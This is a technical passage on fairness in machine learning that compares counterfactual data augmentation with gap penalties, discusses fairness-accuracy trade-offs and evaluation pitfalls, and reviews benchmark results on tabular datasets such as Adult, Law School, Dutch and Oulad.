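As long as r is below 1, the two methods give the same trade-off between fairness and error, so a builder who can't change the training software can use augmentation without getting a worse trade-off.

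Above one copy per person, the gap reverses and grows, so more augmentation is not always fairer. At r = 2, two thirds of the records marked "female" are copies of men, so the model scores women higher than men. The gap is as large as at r = 0.5 but in the other direction, and the added error is four times as high. A measure that ignores the sign of the gap would not show the reversal. The builder can avoid it by giving all copies of a person the same total weight as the original. If the sensitive attribute has three values, each person can have one copy for each of the other two values (r = 2) with no gap.

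The penalty cannot overshoot in this way. Even a huge λ only brings the gap closer to zero.

The increase in squared error from fully closing the gap matches a theorem by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. They assume that people's underlying traits are independent of the sensitive attribute, and that a record and its sensitive attribute together determine those traits exactly. Under these assumptions, the most accurate model that treats each person and their counterfactual version alike averages the best predictions for the two, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. In the example, this average is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. The unavoidable added squared error is the variance of the sensitive attribute times the average squared difference in outcomes, or 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Zhou and colleagues also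 prove that, among perfectly fair models, the one that best fits the original data also best fits data with one correct counterfactual copy per person. Label copying does not change the best perfectly fair model either, even though some copied labels are wrong.

### Where the match breaks down

The exact match depends on several features of the example, including the equal size of the groups. In the earlier example of 100 men and 50 women with repayment rates of 80% and 60%, copying a representative half of each group gave scores of 0.76 and 0.70. A squared penalty tuned to the same gap of 0.06 gives 0.753 and 0.693, with about 1% less added error. Augmentation adds more error here because copies of the larger group strongly influence the smaller group's score.

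Whether a penalty gives the same scores as augmentation also depends on the loss and the form of the penalty. With log loss and equal groups, any penalty on the logit gap produces the same pairs of scores as augmentation, although at different values of λ. A squared penalty on the probability gap produces slightly different pairs, but the difference matters little in practice. At a gap of 0.076, for example, it gives scores of 0.640 and 0.564, while augmentation gives 0.638 and 0.562.

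The change is bigger for models that cannot fit each group separately. A logistic regression applies one income weight to everyone, so a copied record can alter the scores of people unrelated to the original record. An explicit penalty can also have side effects, but they differ because the penalty does not train the model to predict the copy's label.

Copies produced by a trained generator also differ from their originals in more than one column. Suppose the copy is the ten-year-old with a doctorate from the earlier example. Augmentation trains the model to predict a high income for this child. A penalty only pushes the scores of the child and the original adult closer together, which the model can also achieve by lowering the adult's score.

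Augmentation also ignores which original each copy came from, whereas the penalty uses this information. Once the copies are in the training set, the program treats them as separate records. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) presents a method that relies on this kind of link. It groups images that have the same label and show the same person, and penalises the variance of the predictions or losses within each group. For two predictions, the variance is proportional to the square of the difference between them. Only a small fraction of the images need this identity information.

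Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's motivating case is a classifier that detects glasses. In its training photographs, people with glasses appear in lower-quality images. The classifier had an error rate of about 2% on similar test images, but 65% when they reversed the link between glasses and image quality. Image quality acts as a sensitive attribute here because it helps to predict the label in the training data but should not affect the answer.

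The two-group formula can be far off on real records. At 0.45 copies per person, it predicts that the gap will fall by 62%, but Li and colleagues' antidote data, added to the Adult census records at almost exactly that ratio, cut it by only 22% for positive pairs. Their pairs can differ in features besides the sensitive one, and their neural network could not set a separate score for each group. The formula explains why the remedies are related, but it is not a guide to how many samples to add.

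### Learning from few samples

The two-group example assumes the outcome rates are known. With limited data, a model also fits random noise, and the two remedies may differ in how well they prevent that. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares them on this, but for prediction in general and without addressing fairness.

They start with linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise of variance σ². There are N original samples. The copies alter some of the features without changing the true label, and d_aug is the number of independent directions in which they do so. The penalty method fits only the original labels and uses an infinitely large λ, which forces each copy to have the same prediction as its original. Augmentation fits the labels of originals and copies together. Yang and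 colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the expected excess error, the average squared distance between the predictions and the true noise-free values:

- penalty: (d − d_aug)σ²/N
- augmentation: (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug.

With 30 features, 25 of them altered, 50 samples and a noise variance of 1, training with the penalty gives an excess error of 5/50 = 0.1. Training on augmented data gives between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the kind of alteration. Ordinary regression on the 50 original samples also gives an excess error of 0.6 on those samples, so augmentation barely helps in the worst case.

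The penalty does well because it removes coefficients. If altering a feature must not change the prediction, its coefficient has to be zero, and the model has only five coefficients left to estimate. Augmentation discourages nonzero values for the other 25, but those coefficients may still fit noise.

How freely the coefficients can vary depends on how the copies are altered. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues doubled some features in the copies and reversed the sign of others. Reversing a feature causes no disadvantage. Each original with a value of 2, for example, has a copy with −2 and the same label, so the feature cannot help predict the label and its estimated coefficient is exactly zero. Doubled features do not cancel in this way, and a direct calculation shows that each adds about 0.9 to d′, so the excess error is above 0.5 when all 25 are doubled.

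This distinction matters for fairness because flipping a binary sensitive attribute reverses its sign if the two values are coded as −1 and 1. Adding one flipped copy of everyone to the training data removes the attribute's direct effect as completely as an infinite penalty does. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a penalty when only the attribute is flipped. The case for a penalty is stronger when a generator also changes proxies such as working hours or occupation, because those changes seldom cancel.

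Yang and colleagues extend the comparison to a two-layer neural network. If each sample has one copy and the copies alter all directions but one, their bound on the error scales with √(d/N) for augmentation and √(1/N) for the penalty. The difference shrinks as the number of copies increases. These are bounds, so a particular network may behave differently.

### Copies with the wrong label

Theorem 1 assumes that the labels given to the altered copies are correct. Theorem 2 drops this assumption and allows the alterations to change features that affect the label, so some copied labels are systematically wrong. With the best choice of λ, the penalty's excess error still falls to zero as the number of original samples grows. Augmentation keeps a fixed error however much data there is, because the proportion of wrong labels doesn't shrink.

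In a simulation with 50 samples and 30 features, ten of the features affected the label. The augmented copies had noise added to 24 features, including four of those ten. The penalty worked best at λ = 3.2, where it had a lower error than augmentation.

The comparison favours the penalty in that it allows the best λ but gives every copy in the augmented data the same weight as an original. A builder can also vary the number of copies or their weight. In the two-group example, adjusting r below 1 achieves everything that adjusting λ does, and reducing r towards zero removes the error from wrong labels. Some of the advantage in Theorem 2 therefore comes from having any adjustable weight, and λ is just more convenient to adjust.

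Newer theory on augmentation alone separates a model's error into variance, which comes from chance differences between training sets, and bias, which remains however much data there is. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) finds that, in models that cannot represent the true relationship exactly, augmentation mostly reduced variance and raised bias markedly only when the alterations were unrealistically strong. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) cites other work in which the added bias can cancel the gain. For fairness, some of this bias may be intended. In the two-group example, moving the scores from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 closes the gap by introducing bias in the statistical sense.

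### Tests on images

Yang and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-100, using 10,000 labelled training images and seven altered copies of each. The penalty acted on the distance between the model's predictions for an original and its copies. Augmentation reached 69.40% accuracy on average over five runs. The penalty's accuracy depended on λ:

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original images only) | 62.82% |
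| 1 | 68.63% |
| 5 | 70.56% |
| 10 | 70.52% |
| 20 | 68.65% |

The penalty did 1.2 points better than augmentation at λ = 5, but worse at λ = 1 and λ = 20. Its advantage was larger with fewer copies per image, as the theory predicts. At λ = 10, it led by 2.1 points with one copy and by 1.0 with 15.

The order reversed when the copies became too distorted. Yang and colleagues applied one to ten random transformations in a row, such as cropping and flipping, and kept λ at 10.

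| Transformations in a row | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| 2 | 69.32% | 70.65% |
| 5 | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 10 | 69.66% | 68.95% |

Yang and colleagues think that ten transformations often change what a picture shows, so the penalty wrongly enforces equal predictions. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes the best λ for each kind of copy. A smaller λ might have restored the penalty's lead, but the experiment did not include one. A developer who keeps the same λ after switching to a generator that changes the content more often could run into the same problem.

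Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model treats copies alike, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured this separately in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. For each version of a picture, their test finds the versions with the most similar model outputs among all pictures with the same label. The invariance score is the share of these that come from the same original picture. The table compares augmentation alone with augmentation plus a squared penalty on logits.

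| Data and alteration | Accuracy, without / with penalty | Invariance, without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), rotation | 99.0% / 99.3% | 58.3% / 65.4% |
| MNIST, contrast | 98.9% / 99.4% | 37.5% / 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), texture | 86.3% / 82.0% | 94.1% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 81.1% / 78.1% | 54.6% / 55.2% |

The penalty raised invariance every time, though only slightly for rotated photographs. It left accuracy almost unchanged on the digits but lowered it by three to four points on these photographs. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, found a larger effect in worst-case training. A penalty raised the invariance score on rotated digits from 64% to 93% and accuracy on unrotated digits from 94.7% to 99.4%.

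These results are more relevant to fairness than Yang and colleagues' because they compare the outputs for an original and its copies. But the invariance score depends on how similar copies are relative to other pictures with the same label, so two models with the same score could have very different comparable-pair gaps.

### When comparable people really differ in outcome

Yang and colleagues' results apply to fairness only to a limited extent, because changing a borrower's recorded sex may change the chance of repayment, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after being rotated a few degrees. Their theorems rank methods by accuracy, and a more accurate model does not always have a smaller gap.

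If comparable men and women have the same true repayment rate, any gap in the model's scores is noise, and a larger λ reduces both the gap and the error. In this case, which corresponds to Theorem 1, the penalty's accuracy advantage also benefits fairness.

They conflict if the true rates are 0.7 and 0.5. In the two-group example, with n men and n women, the λ that gives the most accurate predictions on average for new borrowers is 5.75/n.

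| People in each group | λ best for accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.179 |
| 1,000 | 0.0058 | 0.198 |

With only ten people in each group, the observed difference is unreliable, so a fairly strong penalty improves accuracy. With 1,000, the difference is clear, and the best λ leaves almost all of it in place. In this setting, the penalty's excess error therefore vanishes, as Theorem 2 predicts, because the unwanted gap returns. Augmentation has a fixed error in the theorem because it keeps the gap closed.

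Tuning λ for accuracy alone, as is usual outside fairness work, may therefore leave hardly any penalty. To choose λ for fairness, a builder must set a limit on the gap or decide explicitly how much accuracy to give up.

The conflict may also come from incorrect labels. Suppose women repay at the same 70% rate as men, but the bank wrongly recorded some of the women's repayments as defaults. Scores of 0.7 for men and 0.5 for women then fit the records best. Moving both scores to 0.6 adds 0.01 to the squared error measured against the recorded rates, but halves the error measured against the true rates, from 0.02 to 0.01.

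*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves a related result for data with selection bias. Under certain kinds of selection, the most accurate counterfactually fair model for the biased data is also the most accurate model of any kind for the unbiased population. The paper finds no comparably simple condition for wrongly recorded labels.

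## What fairness costs in accuracy and how to measure it

Reducing individual unfairness usually changes accuracy too, for up to three reasons. The model may lose information that helps predict the label. The method may do avoidable damage, for instance through unrealistic samples or unstable training. Limiting the model may also stop it from fitting noise, which raises accuracy. A reported accuracy loss of two points is the net result of all three effects, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to fairness itself.

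### Three sources of a change in utility

Zhou and colleagues calculate the minimum increase in prediction loss that perfect counterfactual fairness requires. With log loss, it equals the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much the sensitive attribute A still reveals about the label Y, given a person's underlying traits U. For equal numbers of men and women, with repayment rates of 70% and 50% respectively, it is 0.021, so the average log loss rises from 0.652 to at least 0.673. For numerical predictions, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that the best fair model's extra error is no larger than the unfairness of the best unrestricted model. Perfect fairness therefore adds little error when the unrestricted model is already nearly fair.

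Some methods lose more accuracy than they need to. One way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence, but Zuo and colleagues point out that this can rule out most or all features. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared three methods that all reached perfect fairness. Averaging an ordinary model's scores for each person and their counterfactual counterpart gave the lowest error, so the extra error of the other two methods was avoidable.

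Inaccurate counterparts can further reduce both fairness and accuracy. Suppose errors in the generated people shift the best model's scores by at most 0.05. By Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 3.6, averaging then leaves a mean gap of up to 0.05. In the example with rates of 70% and 50%, the errors can also increase the squared error by up to 0.0056, on top of the unavoidable 0.01.

Augmentation and the gap penalty both lose information as they close the gap, but differ more in the other two sources. Impossible people and wrong copied labels do more damage under augmentation, which trains the model to fit those labels. A penalty's main risks are unrealistic pairs and, if it searches for the worst counterpart, unstable training. Either remedy can reduce overfitting, and the theory in the previous section suggests a penalty does so more when the samples also change proxies.

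### The argument that fairness must cost accuracy

The case for an unavoidable conflict has four steps:

1. The builder measures accuracy against recorded outcomes.
2. In those records, outcomes differ between comparable people of different sexes, so the most accurate model scores them differently.
3. A fair model has to score them alike.
4. The fair model is therefore not the most accurate one.

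The last step is sound, because restricting the choice of models can never improve the best one. But it applies to the best possible models, and a real model trained on limited data can still benefit from the restriction. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

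*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) removes the effects of a sensitive attribute one causal path at a time and calculates how much each removal adds to the loss. On the real datasets it analyses, fairness and utility were almost always in tension. A bank could use this kind of analysis to find, for example, that removing the direct effect of sex adds little to the loss, while removing its effect through career breaks adds more.

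*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that, for almost every possible population, counterfactually fair decision policies are Pareto dominated, which means that another policy does better on every aim. If the aims are accuracy and diversity, for example, requiring counterfactual fairness can reduce both.

### Accuracy against biased labels

Most replies reject the argument's first step. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the example of redlining in the United States, where lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that reproduces those labels scores well on accuracy because it repeats the lenders' discrimination.

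Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, propose judging a model by its accuracy in a fair world that the builder sees only through biased records. One of their small datasets gives the number of people at each level of education who had a good outcome:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

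The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every degree level. The records would look like this if each degree gave both sexes the same chance and someone then changed a third of the women's good outcomes to bad. In that case, the right score for a woman with a master's degree is 0.75. Adding a flipped copy of everyone gives both sexes 0.70, which closes the gap but corrects only part of the bias.

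Data can also be evidence against such an explanation. In another of Favier and colleagues' datasets, men and women succeed equally often with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, but with a master's, men succeed twice as often as women. If men and women with the same degree really had equal chances, label errors that depend only on sex and the true outcome could not produce this pattern. Data that fit the explanation do little to prove it, however, because a real difference between the sexes could also produce the figures in the table.

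*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that an ideal population always exists for which fairness and accuracy don't conflict, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the recorded data. But that population may not resemble the real one.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) offers more direct evidence. It used records of 856 pupils that included their actual school results and people's guesses of those results. The models were trained on the guesses and tested against both. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so the usual way of ranking methods can be misleading. The dataset is small, and the experiment measured fairness between groups, not between comparable people.

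Anthis and Veitch's theorem on selection bias, in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, shows why fairness and accuracy need not fundamentally conflict. For example, a hospital may hold laboratory results mainly for people who are ill or rich, which links wealth to illness in its records even if the two are unrelated in the wider population. A fair model ignores this false link, so it loses no accuracy in the wider population. Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding an artificial sensitive attribute and three kinds of bias to the Adult census data. The table gives accuracy for an ordinary model and a counterfactually fair one.

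| Bias in the training data | Biased data, ordinary / fair | Unbiased data, ordinary / fair |
|---|---|---|
| wrong labels | 82.8% / 77.0% | 80.3% / 82.0% |
| selection by label | 87.7% / 86.1% | 85.7% / 86.6% |
| selection by features | 86.6% / 86.6% | 87.0% / 87.0% |

When trained on wrong labels, the fair model appears to lose almost six points of accuracy on the biased data but gains nearly two on the unbiased data. It is still well below the 86.7% that a model trained on correct labels reached. The theorem doesn't cover training on wrong labels.

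The theorem also assumes that the attribute has no real influence on the outcome. This assumption fails in bank lending if pay discrimination lowers women's incomes and low incomes make loans harder to repay. The difference in repayment is then real, even though its cause is unjust, and a fair model will predict repayment less well. Developers therefore need evidence of how the labels were produced before they dismiss a loss of accuracy as an effect of biased labels.

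### Accurate fairness

Another reply is to choose a criterion that includes accuracy. Li, Wu and Su (2023), in *Accurate Fairness*, require the predictions for a person's comparable counterparts to match that person's true outcome. If the person has outcome y, sensitive attributes a and other features x, the model f must satisfy

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K · d((x, a), (x, a′))

for every alternative a′. The right-hand side is zero for the original person, so that prediction must be correct. Each counterpart may be off by an amount that depends on K. It follows that the predictions for the person and a counterpart are also close to each other, as Dwork and colleagues' condition requires.

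Siamese training runs the same model side by side on a person and on all their copies with protected attributes, such as sex, flipped. Each version has its own penalty weight, which rises while its prediction is too far from the true label and otherwise falls towards zero. Suppose a man repaid his loan, so the label is 1, and the model scores him 0.9 and his female copy 0.6. If his score must match the label and hers may differ by 0.2, he is 0.1 over his limit and she is 0.2 over hers. With a step size of 0.1, his weight rises by 0.01 and hers by 0.02.

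Because every term compares a score with the label and none compares the two scores with each other, the method is closer to augmentation with adjustable weights than to a gap penalty.

Li, Wu and Su averaged results over ten runs on Adult, Compas and a German credit dataset. In the table, "consistent" is the share of people who got the same prediction as all their flipped copies, and "consistent and correct" is the share for whom that prediction was also right.

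| Method | Accuracy | Consistent | Consistent and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.1% | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| SenSeI | 85.1% | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| SenSR | 64.8% | 82.2% | 54.9% |
| Siamese training | 87.4% | 98.6% | 86.7% |

Siamese training removed most of the inconsistency without reducing accuracy. But the comparison doesn't include a model without the sensitive columns, which would be 100% consistent on this test. Siamese training also leads most clearly on the combined measure, which it optimizes for, while SenSeI is slightly more consistent.

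Siamese training raised consistency from 52% to 90% in the smaller of two networks trained on hotel bookings from the travel company Ctrip, with customers' consumption habits as the sensitive attributes. The share of customers with a consistent but wrong prediction also rose, from 11% to 28%. The total share of wrong predictions stayed at about 34%, so a larger share of the errors were consistent.

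The criterion can't resolve a conflict between the outcomes of similar people. Suppose a man repaid a loan and a woman with otherwise identical features defaulted. Unless K is large enough to permit opposite predictions, a model that meets the criterion must predict the same outcome for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

### Comparing methods at equal fairness

Suppose augmentation reaches a gap of 0.12 with a ROC AUC of 0.874, and a penalty reaches a gap of 0.06 with a ROC AUC of 0.861. We can't tell from these two results which method is better, because the penalty is fairer but has lower utility. Comparing the methods requires a trade-off curve for each, made by training models at many augmentation ratios and many values of λ and plotting utility against the gap. If a smaller λ gives a gap of 0.12 and a ROC AUC of 0.878, the penalty is better at that gap.

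The points may not form a smooth curve. Zhao and Ng found that raising λ usually, but not always, reduced unfairness, and they treat the results as a set of available options. To compare their method with SenSeI, they chose the λ that brought the share of unfairly treated people closest to SenSeI's on validation data separate from the test data. Defrance and colleagues instead set limits on unfairness and report each method's best performance within each limit. Some of the pre-processing methods they tested never met the strictest limits at any strength they tried.

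A method without an adjustable setting can also produce a curve of accuracy against fairness. Zhou and colleagues combine the method's scores with an ordinary model's, using λ × fair score + (1 − λ) × ordinary score, and vary λ from 0 to 1.

Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and often how the data is split. SenSR's accuracy in the table above had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across runs. Even if two methods each have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, the difference between their averages over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

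The mean gap can hide the people a model treats worst, so a comparison should also report a high percentile, such as the gap that 5% of pairs exceed. A percentile depends less on a single unusual pair than the maximum does.

### ROC AUC at a fixed threshold

ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while decisions get worse. For example, a fairness method might move every score halfway towards 0.70 while the bank still lends to anyone scoring above 0.65.

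| Applicant | Outcome | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | repaid | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | defaulted | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| D | repaid | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E | defaulted | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| F | defaulted | 0.50 | 0.60 |

ROC AUC is 0.89 both times because the only ranking error is that D, who repays, scores below C, who defaults. The score gap between every two applicants has halved, but the bank now also lends to E, who defaults, so the false positive rate has doubled from one third to two thirds. If a study reported only the mean gap and ROC AUC, the model would appear fairer with no loss of accuracy. The bank could restore its old decisions, including any unfair ones, by raising the threshold to 0.675. In a toxicity classifier, the same kind of shift could remove more harmless comments or let more abuse through.

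A high ROC AUC also doesn't mean that the probabilities are accurate, as *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) stresses. Builders can check this by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs (calibration). "High-risk" flags are also less reliable when the outcome is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates that with an AUC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of these flags are correct if half the population has the outcome, but only about 10% if 3% do. A fair comparison therefore needs error rates at the threshold actually used, as well as ROC AUC.

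### When the fairness measure matches the penalty

Favier and colleagues note that a model trained to improve a particular fairness measure will score well on it by design. Suppose one model is trained with a penalty on logit gaps and another with a penalty on probability gaps, and both are tested on two pairs of comparable people.

| Training penalty | Scores, pair 1 | Scores, pair 2 | Mean logit gap | Mean probability gap |
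|---|---|---|---|---|
| logits | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.078 |
| probabilities | 0.999 / 0.990 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.030 |

Each model comes out ahead on its own measure, so the choice of measure determines which one looks better. Defrance and colleagues found a similar effect with Error Parity, a method that sets a separate threshold for each group. It lost about 12 points of ROC AUC when they evaluated its scores, but it could meet a strict limit on unfairness between two groups with no loss of accuracy when they evaluated yes-or-no decisions, which it was designed for.

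The choice of test pairs can also favour a method. A graph penalty has an advantage if the test connects people by the same rule used to build the graph. Augmentation can benefit too, because the filter for antidote data uses the thresholds that later define the test pairs.

Zhao and Ng compare their method with SenSeI at matched levels of a measure that their own penalty targets, but they also check their method with other measures. Stronger penalties reduced the direct differences between neighbours' predictions, although this check still relies on their definition of a neighbour. They also used a measure from Waller and colleagues, which compares yes-or-no predictions among each person's nearest neighbours. Average consistency on this measure rose from 0.89 to 0.95 on Adult and from 0.88 to 0.99 on Compas. The people rated as inconsistently treated often differed between the two measures,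 and on Compas the two rankings of individuals were in many cases almost unrelated. So even when a model improves on both measures, it can remain unclear whom it still treats unfairly.

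## Comparisons on tabular data about people

In 2023, Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of these methods on personal records. They generated antidote data for five datasets and used it both as extra training records and in AntiDRO, their form of worst-case training. They compared both approaches with five other methods. They measured gaps between real people in held-out test data, whereas earlier tests of SenSR and SenSeI had created comparable people by flipping attributes in real records.

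The models predicted whether someone earns over $50,000 (Adult), whether a defendant will reoffend (Compas), whether a law student will pass the bar exam (Law School), how an online student will finish a course (Oulad) and what occupation someone has (Dutch). Li and colleagues used logistic regression and a three-layer neural network, and averaged the network's results over five runs. They tested the worst-case methods only on the network, because these methods do not work with the standard logistic regression software.

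### The same antidote data used in two ways

The table gives the neural network's results. Gaps are in percentage points, and ROC AUC is on a scale of 0 to 100. The brackets show the percentage change from ordinary training, so −0.26% on Adult is a loss of 0.23 points.

| Dataset | Training | Augmentation ratio | Gap, positive pairs | Gap, negative pairs | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ordinary | none | 33.21 | 13.03 | 88.18 |
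| Adult | augmentation | 45% | 26.05 (−21.6%) | 10.42 (−20.0%) | 87.95 (−0.26%) |
| Adult | AntiDRO | 226% | 17.46 (−47.4%) | 5.48 (−58.0%) | 87.91 (−0.31%) |
| Law School | ordinary | none | 5.38 | 12.55 | 85.70 |
| Law School | augmentation | 56% | 1.59 (−70.4%) | 4.60 (−63.4%) | 86.11 (+0.47%) |
| Law School | AntiDRO | 339% | 1.52 (−71.8%) | 4.10 (−67.3%) | 86.56 (+1.00%) |
| Dutch | ordinary | none | 15.88 | 21.42 | 90.22 |
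| Dutch | augmentation | 205% | 8.71 (−45.1%) | 9.49 (−55.7%) | 87.05 (−3.51%) |
| Dutch | AntiDRO | 771% | 6.34 (−60.0%) | 4.91 (−77.1%) | 88.00 (−2.46%) |
| Oulad | ordinary | none | 6.63 | 6.81 | 65.80 |
| Oulad | augmentation | 523% | 4.09 (−38.3%) | 4.51 (−33.7%) | 64.75 (−1.59%) |
| Oulad | AntiDRO | 748% | 2.86 (−56.8%) | 3.97 (−41.6%) | 64.38 (−2.16%) |

AntiDRO narrowed the gap more than augmentation on all four datasets, although on Law School the two were almost level for positive pairs. It did not consistently reduce utility more than augmentation did. Its ROC AUC was higher than augmentation's on Law School and Dutch, about the same on Adult and slightly lower on Oulad. On Adult, it raised average precision from 70.1 to 71.1, while augmentation lowered it to 69.5.

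The percentages make some improvements look larger than they are. Augmentation's 70% reduction on Law School is only 3.8 points, because the gap for positive pairs was already small, while its 22% reduction on Adult is 7.2 points. On Oulad, a percentage of the full utility score makes the loss look smaller than it is. A random ranking scores 50, so only 15.8 of the ordinary network's 65.8 points reflect skill at prediction. AntiDRO lost 1.4 of those 15.8 points, or 9%.

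On Law School, both methods improved utility as well as fairness. The ordinary network had probably overfitted, since logistic regression, a simpler model, reached a higher ROC AUC (86.14 against 85.70). If so, anything that restrains the network could improve its predictions.

Small test sets make some of these differences uncertain. Adult's test set has 193 positive pairs, and Law School's has 118 negative ones. If the gaps on Adult have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which would fit the reported mean and upper quartile, the mean over 193 independent pairs has a standard error of 1.8 points. Pairs that share a person make the uncertainty larger, while comparing methods on the same pairs makes it smaller. Averaging five training runs doesn't add people to the test set. AntiDRO's lead of 8.6 points over augmentation is still probably not due to chance, and the results on Adult's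 10,412 negative pairs support it.

Some pairs were also treated much worse than the means show. On Dutch, AntiDRO's mean gap for positive pairs was 6.34 points, but its upper quartile was 6.06. More than three quarters of the pairs therefore had a gap below the mean, and a minority with larger gaps raised it. For example, if the lower three quarters averaged 3 points, the remaining quarter would average about 16.

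### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Li and colleagues also tried deleting the sensitive column from both the original data and the augmented data. Each cell in the table gives the mean gap for positive pairs, then ROC AUC.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary | Deletion | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, network | 33.21 / 88.18 | 32.90 / 88.15 | 26.05 / 87.95 | 24.40 / 87.79 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 31.75 / 90.04 | 30.81 / 89.95 | 24.72 / 89.72 | 23.02 / 89.56 |
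| Law School, network | 5.38 / 85.70 | 1.97 / 85.99 | 1.59 / 86.11 | 1.54 / 86.07 |
| Law School, logistic regression | 3.67 / 86.14 | 2.04 / 86.18 | 1.79 / 86.22 | 1.76 / 86.20 |
| Dutch, network | 15.88 / 90.22 | 8.18 / 88.21 | 8.71 / 87.05 | 6.78 / 87.80 |
| Dutch, logistic regression | 17.84 / 89.55 | 8.44 / 87.51 | 9.55 / 85.41 | 7.08 / 87.40 |
| Oulad, network | 6.63 / 65.80 | 4.78 / 65.51 | 4.09 / 64.75 | 4.00 / 64.97 |
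| Oulad, logistic regression | 8.41 / 63.04 | 5.42 / 62.52 | 6.42 / 62.17 | 5.10 / 60.82 |

Deleting the sensitive attribute, marital status, barely helped on Adult, where it narrowed the gap by 1% for the network and 3% for logistic regression. Most of the information about marital status is still in the "relationship" column. A generator that changes both columns could help more on Adult than on the other datasets.

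Deletion did much better on other datasets. For the network on Law School, it achieved 90% of augmentation's reduction in unfairness. It beat augmentation on both fairness and ROC AUC for both models on Dutch, and for logistic regression on Oulad. A builder who compared augmentation only with ordinary training on these datasets would attribute the improvement to the generated people, even though most of it is possible without them.

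Augmentation may have done so badly on Dutch because it made so many copies. The sensitive attribute is sex, which has two values in these records, so the ratio of 205% means about two opposite-sex copies per person. That many copies reverses the gap in the earlier two-group example. Li and colleagues' measure ignores the sign of the gap, so it can't show whether the gap reversed here, but another result supports this explanation. Removing sex from the augmented data raised ROC AUC by 0.75 points for the network and 2.0 points for logistic regression, and also narrowed the gap. ROC AUC would have fallen if sex had been a useful feature, so it had probably become misleading.

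AntiDRO is less exposed to this problem because it uses only one copy of a person at each training step, with the same weight as the original. Li and colleagues attribute AntiDRO's better results to its choice of the worst sample. On Dutch, the lower total weight of the copies may matter too.

In the table, AntiDRO's advantage also looks smaller against augmentation plus deletion. On Dutch, augmentation plus deletion is almost as good, with a gap of 6.78 against AntiDRO's 6.34 and a ROC AUC of 87.80 against 88.00. The two are also close on Law School. On Oulad, AntiDRO has a smaller gap but a lower ROC AUC. It leads by a wide margin only on Adult, where its gap is 17.5 points against 24.4 at about the same ROC AUC. Deleting the sensitive column might have improved AntiDRO's results further, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

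On the Dutch dataset, some loss of utility was probably unavoidable. Men and women in these records have different occupations, and a model that treats them alike loses that information. Deleting the sex feature lowered the network's ROC AUC by 2.0 points, and most other methods that roughly halved the gap lowered it by 2.0 to 2.4. Augmentation alone lowered it by 3.2 points, so about one point of that loss was probably avoidable.

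The choice of base model also mattered. On Adult, logistic regression with antidote data had a smaller gap and a higher ROC AUC than the network with antidote data. It also predicted better than AntiDRO by 1.8 points, but its gap was 7.3 points wider. A builder who compared only fairness methods on the network would miss this option.

### The amount of antidote data

AntiDRO used five times as much antidote data as augmentation did on Adult, six times as much on Law School and almost four times as much on Dutch. More data gives AntiDRO more samples to choose from, so the main results do not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the amount of data.

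Li and colleagues partly address this by testing a range of ratios. On Adult, they added 45% to 406% antidote data for augmentation and 45% to 225% for AntiDRO. More antidote data generally reduced unfairness under both methods, and AntiDRO still had the best trade-off. They tested augmentation at up to nearly twice AntiDRO's highest ratio, so a shortage of data can't explain its lower performance on Adult. Extra copies are less likely to reverse the gap there than on Dutch, because marital status has several values and the copies can be spread among them.

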